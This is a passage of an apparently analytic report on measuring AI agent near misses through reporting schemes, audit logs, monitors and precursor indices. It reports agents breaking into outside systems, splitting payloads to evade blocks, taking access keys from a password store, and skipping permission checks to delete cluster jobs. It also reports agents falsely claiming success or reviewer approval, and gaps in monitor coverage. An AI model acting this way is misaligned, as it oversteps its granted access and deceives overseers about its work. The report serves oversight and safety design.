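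Google also said that its drivers had taken over thousands of other times for reasons unrelated to safety, and it did not report those. That seems fair, since a driver may take over just to park. But this practice left each company to judge which of its own events to count.

In 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported about 18,000 miles per disengagement, up from about 200 a year earlier. That put it ahead of Waymo (Google's former self-driving project), at about 13,200, and General Motors' Cruise, at about 12,200. Baidu's cars may have improved, but a nearly ninetyfold increase in one year suggests that the company also changed its routes or what it counted.

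Even if every company had counted honestly and in the same way, the ranking would have meant little. Baidu's figure came from six disengagements in about 108,000 miles. The 95% range for its true rate runs from roughly one disengagement per 8,000 miles to one per 49,000, which includes both competitors' rates. The companies also drove in different places, and far more can go wrong in a mile of driving in central San Francisco than in a quiet suburb. Waymo and Cruise both publicly criticised using disengagements to compare companies.

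Tesla classed the system it sold to customers as driver assistance, so the definition excluded the miles those customers drove from the state's disengagement figures.

The disengagement rate did not determine how closely the state supervised a company, but journalists ranked companies by it, so a low rate was valuable. A careful test driver takes over early, which raises the rate. The rankings therefore gave companies a reason to tell drivers to wait longer, whether or not any did.

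In 2025, the department proposed replacing disengagement reports with data on hard braking, stuck vehicles, and system failures that affect driving. A sensor can measure hard braking without anyone deciding whether a takeover was necessary for safety. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to count every payment the approver rejects and let an analyst decide later which were dangerous.

### A pilot's report goes to NASA

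American aviation instead makes reporting safe for the person who does it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish anybody.

CircleID's *Safe for Whom* describes how its writer, Gabriel Accascina, once flew into restricted airspace near a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction, and Accascina heard permission to enter when the controller had said to stay out. The mistake had no consequences, but the same confusion could have put another pilot in front of an airliner. Accascina reported it because NASA would protect the writer's identity and the report would bring limited immunity.

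The immunity has strict limits. According to Tamuz, the FAA can still act against a pilot who has filed a report, but it will not suspend the pilot's certificate, so the pilot can keep flying. The FAA also waives fines for inadvertent violations if the pilot files within ten days, according to a comparison by TinyFish. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. NASA also returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, without keeping a copy.

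Pilots respond to these incentives. Tamuz describes short reports that pilots seem to file only to protect themselves, such as a note that they left their assigned altitude. But other reports explain in detail how an accident could have happened, and some describe dangers that involved no violation, so the writer gains nothing by filing them. By contrast, a pilot who reports a near collision to the FAA's own system may be punished based on that report.

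NASA keeps reports confidential by removing the airline's name as well as the pilot's, but this means nobody can use them to find and correct a problem at one airline. NASA also cannot order changes. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents.

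American Airlines set up a programme that avoids some of these problems by involving the regulator directly. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials receives the reports. Pilots who admit to an unintentional violation get an administrative reprimand instead of a harsher penalty, and the airline can change its training or procedures.

A reporting system like NASA's would be useful for learning about new ways AI agents fail, but it would be a poor basis for deciding when to tighten oversight. A regulator cannot restrict an agent without knowing whose it is, and it cannot rely on a trend in voluntary reports. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft but only a few companies build the most capable models. Readers could have identified OpenAI from a report of 1,200 agents sharing a message board, even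 if the report didn't name the company.

The protection may work better inside a company. The payments company could promise not to discipline an approver who reports a mistake. It could still record which agent was involved and score the event in full.

### What reformers have proposed for agents

GovAI's brief of September 2026 recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as events during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine near misses that were serious enough. The brief also proposes trial safe harbours, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they reported early and candidly. Developers would have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they had made them.

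These measures depend on each other. A legal duty to report achieves little if nobody can discover a breach, which is why GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must keep. Without some protection, companies have reason to interpret "near miss" narrowly. Trying the safe harbours on a small scale first is sensible, because a badly designed one could let a reckless company escape responsibility by reporting itself quickly. Aviation's exclusions for deliberate violations and repeat offenders would be a reasonable starting point.

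An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, also argued that protection from liability would make developers less reluctant to disclose. For a voluntary scheme, it suggested that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A company would then risk losing its deposit by keeping quiet, but someone would still have to judge its good faith without knowing what it had left out.

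Matias and Zhang think New York's RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend systems that make reporting cheaper and stronger standards on conflicts of interest. They also want reports from every company that helps supply or run an agent, because the developer of an openly available model often can't see what happens after somebody downloads it. If a payments company's agent nearly pays a forger, for example, that company may be the only one that knows.

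Lawmakers might not grant immunity. A reader who commented on Accascina's article thought they would be hard to persuade after a summer of agent breakouts. The reader also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft on radar without a pilot's report, while outsiders have no comparable view of AI companies.

The industry's own proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), offers no immunity. It is a draft from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and others wrote it, modelling it on NASA's system, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members would report agent incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and recommend improvements.

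Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists what members would have to report, including unauthorised access to somebody else's system, breaches of confidential information, and cases in which an agent keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised. Members would also have to report certain near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and believing that an environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report. Anthropic's break-ins would therefore have been reportable once discovered.

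Members would have four business days to send SAFE a first report, 30 days to publish preliminary findings where appropriate, and 90 days to report on repairs. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

Unlike NASA's system, SAFE has no formal safe harbour and no neutral public body to receive reports. Without a safe harbour, a company's near-miss report could later be used against it in court. The draft calls for independent governance, but governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, and thinks a company should not be the sole judge of whether publishing a lesson is safe.

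SAFE does not appear to be in operation. The Linux Foundation published the draft for comment on 4 August 2026. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments, and Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) described it as proposed. No public announcement of its adoption seems to have followed. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but a company can welcome a draft without committing to share anything.

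## What can agent audit logs show?

An audit log can capture a near miss that nobody reported, because software records the agent's instructions, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results while the agent works. A company with a good log doesn't need its approver to file a report every time a forged invoice arrives. But somebody still has to find the forgery among thousands of ordinary invoices, and the log will lack some of the facts an analyst needs.

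### The fields an analyst needs

To score a near miss, an analyst has to know what started it, which barriers it got past and which ones were left. For the payments agent, that takes at least nine kinds of record:

| Field | What an analyst can learn from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether a command came from the company or from text the agent read | A line in an invoice tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details |
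| Tool calls | What the agent did, in what order, and which checks it skipped | The agent edits the supplier's record, then requests the payment |
| Permissions | Which barriers were weak or missing, and since when | The agent has been able to edit supplier records since March |
| Blocked actions | Which barrier worked, and what the agent tried next | The payee check rejects a payment, and the agent tries another account |
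| Approvals and overrides | Who let an action through or cancelled a block | A finance employee approves the payment at 16:52 |
| Model version | Which agent the failure rates describe | An engineer installed a new model the day before |
| Identity | Which agent acted, and for whom | The invoice agent acted for the finance department |
| Result | How the event ended | The bank recovers the money |
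| Total tasks run | Exposure | The agent made 1,000 payments that quarter |

One missing field can greatly change an event's score. Suppose an analyst catches the forged invoice after the agent has edited the supplier's record but before the agent pays it. If the log omits the edit, the payee check still seems to protect the company, and the event scores 0.001 instead of 0.05.

The log should also show what the agent did after a block. Anthropic tested whether a program that blocks dangerous actions would have stopped its models' break-ins at outside organisations. In a limited number of reruns, Claude Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, while Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking its real target. A log that recorded only the blocks would make the two models look much more alike than they were.

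The payments company can easily measure exposure because it knows how many invoices it gave the agent. The developer of the underlying model may find this much harder. According to jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on AI research, Anthropic's study of how independently agents work covered individual requests to its public interface rather than whole sessions. If an agent sends 40 requests while paying one invoice, the developer may not be able to distinguish them from 40 separate tasks.

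### What never reaches the log

A company's log usually covers only its own systems. When Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic's log could show that the model had submitted a form, but not that the notification had gone to a spam folder. The same problem arose with the break-ins. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed its research model's attack if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it, which suggests that the rest of the transcript may not have made the harm clear.

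The victim's records may not fill the gap, since the first two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. The payments company is better off because it can compare its log with its bank statements, although it may have to wait several days to learn whether a recall succeeded.

A log also can't show whether an approver read a request. According to the jc-aiwiki notes, 73% of tool calls have a human in the loop, but that person may approve everything without looking. Approval times provide some evidence, since someone who approves a four-page invoice three seconds after opening it almost certainly didn't read it. A five-minute delay, however, doesn't prove that the approver was reading. The test forgeries described earlier are a better measure.

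Agents can also make false entries. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched 8,600 real coding agent sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions, and there were severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Others claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it hadn't. So the approval system should write the approval record, and the agent's account of the result should go in a separate field.

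Many logs also include the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This reasoning can help explain a mistake, but it isn't a reliable record of what caused the mistake. Anthropic based its July explanation of the break-ins on Claude's written reasoning, and said in September that it should not have made such strong claims from Claude's words alone.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. It used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts so that it could disclose any incidents quickly, but the agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. The first count was too low because the list of transcripts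 was incomplete, so reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have helped.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as many other evaluations, training environments, and logs of subagents (agents started by another agent). Software searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

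The second search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a very small sample. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search. The first stage looked for internet access, so it could easily have discarded a transcript in which an agent deleted files or misused a permission inside the company's own network.

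The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could run a search this large, and that companies have a legal duty to report an incident only once they know about it. This gives companies an incentive to search less thoroughly so that they have less to report.

### Monitors that read the logs

Searching old logs months later is too slow to decide whether to restrict an agent, so developers also use AI models to read new logs soon after the agent finishes. OpenAI described its system in a 2026 post, *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*. According to Shapiro's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (2026), the monitor reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results. It assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session ending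 and alerts staff to anything suspicious.

Reading whole sessions is useful because an agent can spread a forbidden action over many steps. In one case OpenAI published, an agent was blocked and tried to split its payload into small pieces so that no single step would look suspicious. It eventually found a permitted solution. A monitor that checked one tool call at a time might not have flagged the attempt.

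Over about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the monitor, and none led to an alert of the highest severity. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own. But OpenAI said it could not yet confidently estimate how many events the monitor missed in real use.

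OpenAI also said that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored. Two outside researchers, Rein and Kaufman, later examined the system from 21 July to 11 August, mainly to estimate what fraction of agent activity OpenAI monitored and to assess whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives their estimate as roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, apparently the share that OpenAI monitored.

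If so, OpenAI was not monitoring somewhere between 6% and 25% of the traffic. The two figures may not conflict directly, because OpenAI's covered coding agents and the researchers' covered agents more generally. A precursor index would need the broader figure. The researchers also found several new vulnerabilities in the system. OpenAI says that it was already expanding the monitoring when the researchers arrived, and that it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, though METR has not checked the fixes.

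Anthropic's monitors check only a sample of some kinds of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, says that one monitor checked 25% of the most consequential tool calls by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal requests that involved tools. After a second stage removed false alarms, researchers read about 50 cases a week.

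A monitor that reads 0.2% of requests has a 1 in 500 chance of reading a single bad one. If it selects each request independently, it has about a 63% chance of reading at least one request from an attack that takes 500, but that request may look harmless on its own. Anthropic said in September that it had extended its monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents.

Even a monitor that reads everything can reach the wrong conclusion. The Anthropic monitor that accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation flagged very little of the attack. It flagged far more when Anthropic showed it only the messages, tool calls and results, without the model's reasoning. But the monitor caught the research model's attack largely because of what that model had written. A company might therefore want two monitors, one with access to the reasoning and one without.

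Ordinary cloud services also rely partly on people to notice problems. In the study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents. Automated monitors didn't necessarily miss all of these, since people may sometimes have reported a problem first. The percentage covers only incidents that people or monitors noticed, so we can't tell from it how many both missed.

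### Estimating what nobody flagged

A company with two monitors can estimate how many events both of them missed. Suppose the first monitor flags 60 real events, the second flags 40, and 20 events appear on both lists. The second monitor found a third of the events that the first one found. If the two work independently, the second should have found about a third of all events, so there should be about three times 40 in total:

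$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{20} = 120$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of events each monitor flagged, and *m* is the number both flagged. The monitors found 80 different events, so they missed about 40. With numbers this small, the 95% range for the total is roughly 90 to 146. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, putting them back, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

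The estimate is too low if the monitors tend to miss the same cases. Suppose another 80 forged invoices are written well enough that neither monitor flags them. The formula still gives 120, although the true total is 200. Two monitors that run on the same model, or that both rely on the agent's reasoning, are likely to have this problem.

The formula can also give an estimate that is too high. If one monitor looks for altered bank details and the other for leaked personal data, they will rarely flag the same event. With an overlap of only five, the formula gives 480, mostly because the monitors were looking for different things. A company should therefore make a separate estimate for each type of accident.

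Someone also has to check that the flagged events are real. If ten of each monitor's flags were false alarms, and the two monitors had no false alarms in common, the estimate would fall from 120 to 75.

OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employee reports is weak evidence that the monitor missed no events. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported, so *m* equals $n_2$ and the same formula implies that it missed none. But employees probably notice the most obvious events, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. The match could also be due to chance if employees reported few events. If they had reported only ten, a monitor that catches 75% of such events would still have a 6% chance of catching all ten.

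A company can avoid shared blind spots by having people read a random sample of the logs that no monitor flagged. Suppose they read 3,000 logs and find no missed events. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to payments without a loss, the true rate of missed events could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10 million unflagged logs would contain about 10,000 missed events.

To lower that limit to 100, reviewers would have to read 300,000 logs without finding anything. At five minutes a log, this would take 25,000 hours. Concentrating on the logs where a missed event would be most dangerous takes much less time. For example, the agent might have changed a supplier's bank details in only 100,000 of the 10 million. If reviewers read 3,000 of these and find nothing, that group probably contains no more than about 100 missed events. Reviewers would still need to sample the other 9.9 million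 separately.

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every missed event they read. If they overlook half, the limit for the 10 million logs doubles to about 20,000. Random sampling also can't reveal events that left no trace in the log or happened where nobody kept one.

Companies can plant test events to measure the whole process. If a monitor flags 80% of the test events, a second-stage filter keeps 75% of those, and a human reviewer takes 90% of the rest seriously, the company will act on

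$$0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.90 = 54\%$$

Quoting only the first figure would make the process look much better than it is. The test events also have to resemble real ones. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to secretly sabotage the company's code, but Shapiro reports that OpenAI considered the test unrealistically easy in many ways.

### Missing and altered records

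An agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of jobs from a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, an employee had given the agent an open-ended task, and old instructions caused it to start subagents that skipped the usual permission checks. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its monitors did not cover the subagents. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

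A log can also be empty because the program that writes to it has stopped. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges with contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so for eleven months anyone who checked that record would have seen nothing wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the company's risk report. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse.

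A company can guard against this by sending a harmless test event through each monitor every hour. If no flag appears, the monitor is broken, and the company knows to within an hour when the fault began.

Somebody might also alter the log deliberately, including an agent that has permission to edit files. One defence is to link the records with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data does. The code for each record depends on the record itself and on the previous code:

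$$h_n = H(\text{record}_n,\ h_{n-1})$$

If someone changes record 500, its code changes, and so does every code after it. Anyone who kept a copy of a later code can then tell that the log has changed. The company should keep those copies where neither the agent nor its operators can edit them, because otherwise someone could alter the record, recalculate the codes, and replace the copies to match.

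Hashes can't reveal an action that never entered the log. To find one, the company needs to compare the log with a separate record, such as a bank statement. If the bank lists 1,000 payments in a quarter and the log contains 990, ten are missing. There may be no such record when an agent reads a confidential file, so the company should have the file server keep its own log.

### Several agents, one payment

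Now suppose the company splits the work among three agents. One reads invoices, the second maintains supplier records, and the third makes payments. The first agent accepts the forged invoice as genuine and asks the second to change the bank details, and the third then pays the new account. The second and third agents followed ordinary requests from another agent, so their logs look normal. An analyst who read the three logs separately might blame the payment agent or notice nothing.

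To connect the steps, the company can give each task a number that every agent must pass on, and record which agent or person made each request. It can then trace the payment back to the invoice, count the three steps as one event, and see that the agent that reads the invoices is the best one to fix.

This works only when agents communicate through channels that the company records. OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board before the Hugging Face breach. No task number would have linked an agent that left a note there to the hundreds that acted on it, so investigators would have had to match the content and timing of the messages.

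Shared logins cause a simpler problem. If all three agents use the same bank login, the bank's records can't show which one paid. An agent may also find a login it wasn't supposed to use. In another case from OpenAI that Shapiro describes, a coding agent couldn't connect to the messaging service Slack, so it took access keys from the computer's password store. A log that identified users only by their keys could have attributed the agent's actions to the keys' owner. Each agent should have its own login, and the log should record both the login's owner and the program that used it.

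### How long to keep a log

Logs need to be kept for longer than faults can go unnoticed. Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days and the January break-in after about seven months. If it had deleted its evaluation logs after 30 days, it would probably have found neither. Nuclear analysts look back up to a year for faults that overlapped.

But keeping logs for a long time conflicts with privacy. A complete log of the payments agent would contain suppliers' bank details, employees' emails and anything else the agent read, and a thief who stole it could use it to write better forgeries. One compromise is to delete the full text after a few months and keep the tool calls, permissions, approvals and results for longer. The company could still calculate most scores, but it could no longer check whether an invoice had contained a hidden instruction.

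Developers and their customers also disagree about how long data should be kept. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had arranged for it to keep none. Anthropic argues that some attacks look harmless one request at a time, and says it has caught several only by looking across many requests. Thirty days may be enough to detect an attack in progress, but it is a short time for studying a fault that lasts for months.

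The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Providers must also give national authorities access to these logs if the authorities request it and give reasons.

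These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them for many systems until as late as December 2027. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk anyway. Article 12 says what the logs should help people do, such as identify risks, but it lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record who verified each match. A precursor analyst would want a similar record of who approved each agent action that needs approval.

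### Letting outsiders look

Outsiders have had very different levels of access to developers' logs. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. Rein and Kaufman could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI, and the public has seen only a summary.

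Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic withheld the names of organisations whose websites its models had misused, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems. An outside reviewer can examine such details in confidence and publish the totals.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose putting independent evaluators inside AI companies to test specific claims, such as whether monitors cover every internal use of agents and whether they would detect an agent running without permission. A first pilot with OpenAI has been announced. These evaluators could draw their own random samples of unflagged logs, because a company that chooses the sample can leave out the logs it would rather nobody read.

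METR's investigation of Anthropic's break-ins comes closer to this. The initial agreement, which lasts eight weeks and can be extended, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. METR could use that access to count similar events that did no harm.

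## Would a precursor rule decide oversight better than a count?

A company that has counted its harmless events still has to decide what to do about them. Four possible rules are a count of losses, a count of near misses, a precursor index, and a mixed rule. We can compare them by applying each to the same invented data for the payments agent.

### Four rules and two quiet quarters

Suppose the company now handles larger invoices, so a lost payment costs it $400,000. If an investigation still costs about $400, a score of 0.001 is enough to justify one, and every wrong payment counts as a precursor. The agent makes the same number of payments in each of two quarters:

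| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments that the payee check stopped (0.001 each) | 200 | 120 |
| Wrong payments that only the approver stopped (0.05 each) | 2 | 8 |
| Total near misses | 202 | 128 |
| Precursor index | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Payments lost | 0 | 0 |

A rule that counts losses would leave oversight unchanged in both quarters. A rule that tightens oversight at 150 near misses would tighten it only in the first. But the index rises by about 73% from the first quarter to the second, while near misses fall by more than a third.

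The index should rise here because the payee check has probably got worse. The check is supposed to miss 2% of wrong payments, so it should have missed about three in the second quarter. It missed eight, which would happen by chance only about once in 200 quarters. The total doesn't show this problem because minor events fell.

The mixed rule uses the index for most events but requires immediate action on a few grave ones. On these totals, it gives the same result as the index. The results would differ if, in one of the eight serious cases, the agent had changed a supplier's bank details by following an instruction in an invoice. The company would then remove the agent's editing rights that day instead of at the end of the quarter.

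This example favors the index because minor events fell while serious ones rose. If both had risen, the raw count would have given the same warning with much less work.

### Turning the index into a decision

Suppose tighter review means a second approver for every payment, which costs $150,000 a quarter and prevents 80% of losses. If the next quarter resembles the last one, the review is worth

$$\text{index} \times \$400{,}000 \times 0.8$$

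That comes to $96,000 on the first quarter's index and about $166,000 on the second's, so only the second justifies the review. The review breaks even at an index of about 0.47.

The margin in the second quarter is small, and changing one assumption can reverse the decision:

| Assumption changed | Second-quarter index | Value of review | Worth $150,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | $166,400 | Yes |
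| Recalls fail 25% of the time, not 50% | 0.26 | $83,200 | No |
| Review prevents 70% of losses, not 80% | 0.52 | $145,600 | No |
| The approver misses 20% of wrong payments, not 10% | 1.04 | $332,800 | Yes |
| Only payments that passed the payee check count | 0.40 | $128,000 | No |

The last row scores only the eight payments that got past the payee check, which removes the double counting that also affects the nuclear index. After that correction, there is no longer a case for a second approver.

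The comparison between quarters is more robust. Halving the recall failure rate halves both indexes, to 0.15 and 0.26, so the second quarter still looks 73% worse. An index can therefore help show whether risk is rising even if it is a poor guide to whether a particular safeguard is justified.

The calculation also assumes that recent events help predict future ones. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested a version of this assumption on records of coding agents and on 950 runs of a separate agent test. On both datasets, a model given an agent's earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model without that information. But these were errors within a single session or run, so the result doesn't show that one bad quarter predicts another, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

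They then simulated a supervisor who could hand a project to an AI system or take it back. In projects that began under AI control, raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below its starting value to 25% above it reduced the share of time under human control from 76% to about 14%. So even a supervisor who tracks errors carefully may make very different decisions depending on the cost of human control.

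### Guesses that look like measurements

The index of 0.52 is a rough estimate. If the recall failure rate comes from ten test cases, its 95% range runs from 19% to 81%, and the review could be worth anywhere from about $63,000 to $270,000. It could take about 400 tests to establish that recalls fail more than 45% of the time, the approximate break-even point.

Counting doesn't avoid this problem, because it also relies on assumptions about probability, and we know those assumptions are wrong. A raw count treats a payment that the payee check blocked as being as dangerous as one that only the approver stopped. A harm count gives both a weight of zero.

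The National Academy of Engineering committee acknowledged that estimates of an accident's likelihood can vary by orders of magnitude. It cited forecasting research showing that people usually judge better when they break a problem into parts, partly because errors in one part may offset errors in another. That is some reason to prefer an estimate built from three barriers to a single guess, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction.

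The company could also use a coarser scale, as European aviation authorities already do under the rules in *The common European risk classification scheme*, from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. An assessor first identifies the accident an event could have become and how many people it could have killed. The assessor then adds up fixed weights for the barrier that stopped the event and any barriers that remained before the accident. The score rises tenfold for each step closer to the accident.

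Suppose two airliners with more than 100 passengers each nearly collide. If a cockpit warning prevents the collision and the two barriers behind it are intact, the event scores 1,000. If the warning fails and a last-moment manoeuvre saves the aircraft, with one barrier left, it scores 100,000. The scheme provides these numbers so that analysts can add events together. They don't have to decide whether a barrier fails 25% or 50% of the time, but the scores still depend on weights that someone chose.

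Another response is to find a decision that doesn't depend on the uncertain number. Suppose a second approver for payments to new or altered accounts costs only $30,000 a quarter and prevents as many losses. The break-even index would then fall to about 0.09, and the review would be worthwhile even if recalls failed only 19% of the time.

### Accidents nobody modelled

An event tree cannot score an accident that nobody thought of, and agents have already found routes that their operators did not expect. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 published incidents. In all seven that involved several agents, the agents communicated through an improvised channel, such as a dormant public wiki.

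Safeguards can also fail in ways that an analyst wouldn't think to include. During the January break-in, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. It tried to stop seven more times, according to the Anthropic report that Bouke quotes. An analyst who assumed that an agent could end its own task would have scored that test as safer than it was.

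Nuclear models have had large gaps as well. The NRC didn't finish adding earthquakes to its plant models until December 2017, and it began considering high winds in its analyses of degraded conditions in 2020. In 2024, most of the models still left out fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts had to judge those risks from other evidence.

This is a good reason not to rely on an index alone, but a company that goes back to counting losses will discover an unknown path only after someone has been harmed. It can instead watch the boundaries that an agent should never cross. An agent in an isolated test shouldn't be on the internet, whatever it might do there. Bouke found open internet access from a supposedly isolated environment in 19 of the 22 incidents. The sample contains only incidents that somebody noticed and published, so the true share may differ, but a rule about that one fault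 would have been useful.

### When the agent changes

A company can make its old estimates useless even without replacing the agent's model, for instance by letting the agent try more times before it must stop.

Bouke shows how much this can matter. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of completing its task properly and a 1% chance of doing something outside its permitted scope, and that it otherwise tries again. Over *K* attempts, the chance that it ends up outside its scope is

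$$F(K) = 0.5 \times \left(1 - 0.98^{K}\right)$$

This is about 9% with ten attempts and about 43% with 100, although the agent is no more likely to misbehave on any single attempt. The real change could be larger or smaller, because an agent that knows how many attempts remain may behave differently.

Harm counts become outdated for the same reasons, and they take longer to replace. At the second quarter's rate, the payments company would see about 20 wrong payments in the first two weeks after an upgrade, but would expect to wait more than seven months for a single loss. It could keep a second approver in place for those two weeks and then recalculate the index, which would reveal any large change in how often the agent goes wrong. The company would learn less about the approver, since few of the 20 payments would reach that stage.

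### How often each rule gets it wrong

Even if all the probabilities are correct, the number of serious events will vary from quarter to quarter by chance. Suppose the first quarter's figures are the averages for a fairly safe period and the second's are the averages for a more dangerous one. If events occur independently, and the approver and the recall fail as often as the company thinks, we can calculate how often each rule would fire:

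| Rule for tightening oversight | Chance of firing in the safer period | Chance of firing in the more dangerous period |
|---|---|---|
| One or more lost payments | 11% | 36% |
| 150 or more near misses | Almost 100% | 3% |
| Index of 0.47 or more | 22% | 85% |
| Six or more wrong payments past the payee check | 3% | 88% |

The index detects the dangerous period far more often than the loss count, but it also produces twice as many false alarms. This is mostly because any payment that gets past both the check and the approver scores at least 0.5, which exceeds the threshold by itself.

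The last rule, a simple count that uses no probabilities, does best because it counts failures of the payee check, which is what got worse. If the approver had instead started missing half of the wrong payments in an otherwise safe period, that count would still fire only 3% of the time, while the index would fire in about two-thirds of quarters. A company may therefore not need an index if it knows which barrier is likely to weaken, but an index is more useful if it doesn't.

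A false alarm can also disrupt work that would have succeeded, as well as taking up the reviewer's time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors that watch another agent do office work in a simulation. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor can let the agent proceed or substitute a different action, but it can intervene only once per run. The supervisor is told that failing to prevent an error and interrupting an agent that would have succeeded both count against it. A company should likewise record both missed warnings and unnecessary restrictions when it judges its own rule.

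### Whoever sets the probabilities

The most serious objection may be that a company can avoid a restriction without hiding any events. A manager who doesn't want to pay for a second approver only has to argue that recalls fail 25% of the time, and the index falls from 0.52 to 0.26.

*The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide to deciding how much authority to give security agents, guards against a similar trick. It classifies a deletion as a deletion even if the company keeps a backup. Otherwise, a team could make any dangerous action look mild by adding a way to recover from it, and the label would be wrong on the day the backup failed. The payments company could similarly assume that recalls fail unless recent tests show they work.

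Gomez and colleagues warn of the same problem with ongoing harms. If nobody agrees on categories and thresholds first, each developer will in effect set its own baseline. They also think there are too few recorded AI incidents to establish reliable baselines yet, and that developers would probably have to pool their data.

The best protection is to have someone else set the numbers before the quarter begins. Aviation law offers a model. *Quality and content of occurrence reports*, an article of that law, requires certain reports to include a risk classification. The aviation authority reviews the classification, amends it if necessary and endorses it, so the reporting organisation can propose a low score but can't make it final.

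Actual losses provide a second check. An index of 0.26 a quarter implies about one loss a year. If the company loses four payments in a year, either it has been very unlucky (the chance of four or more is about 2%) or the probabilities behind the index are too low. This check is slow, but losses recorded on a bank statement are hard to dispute.

### A mixed rule

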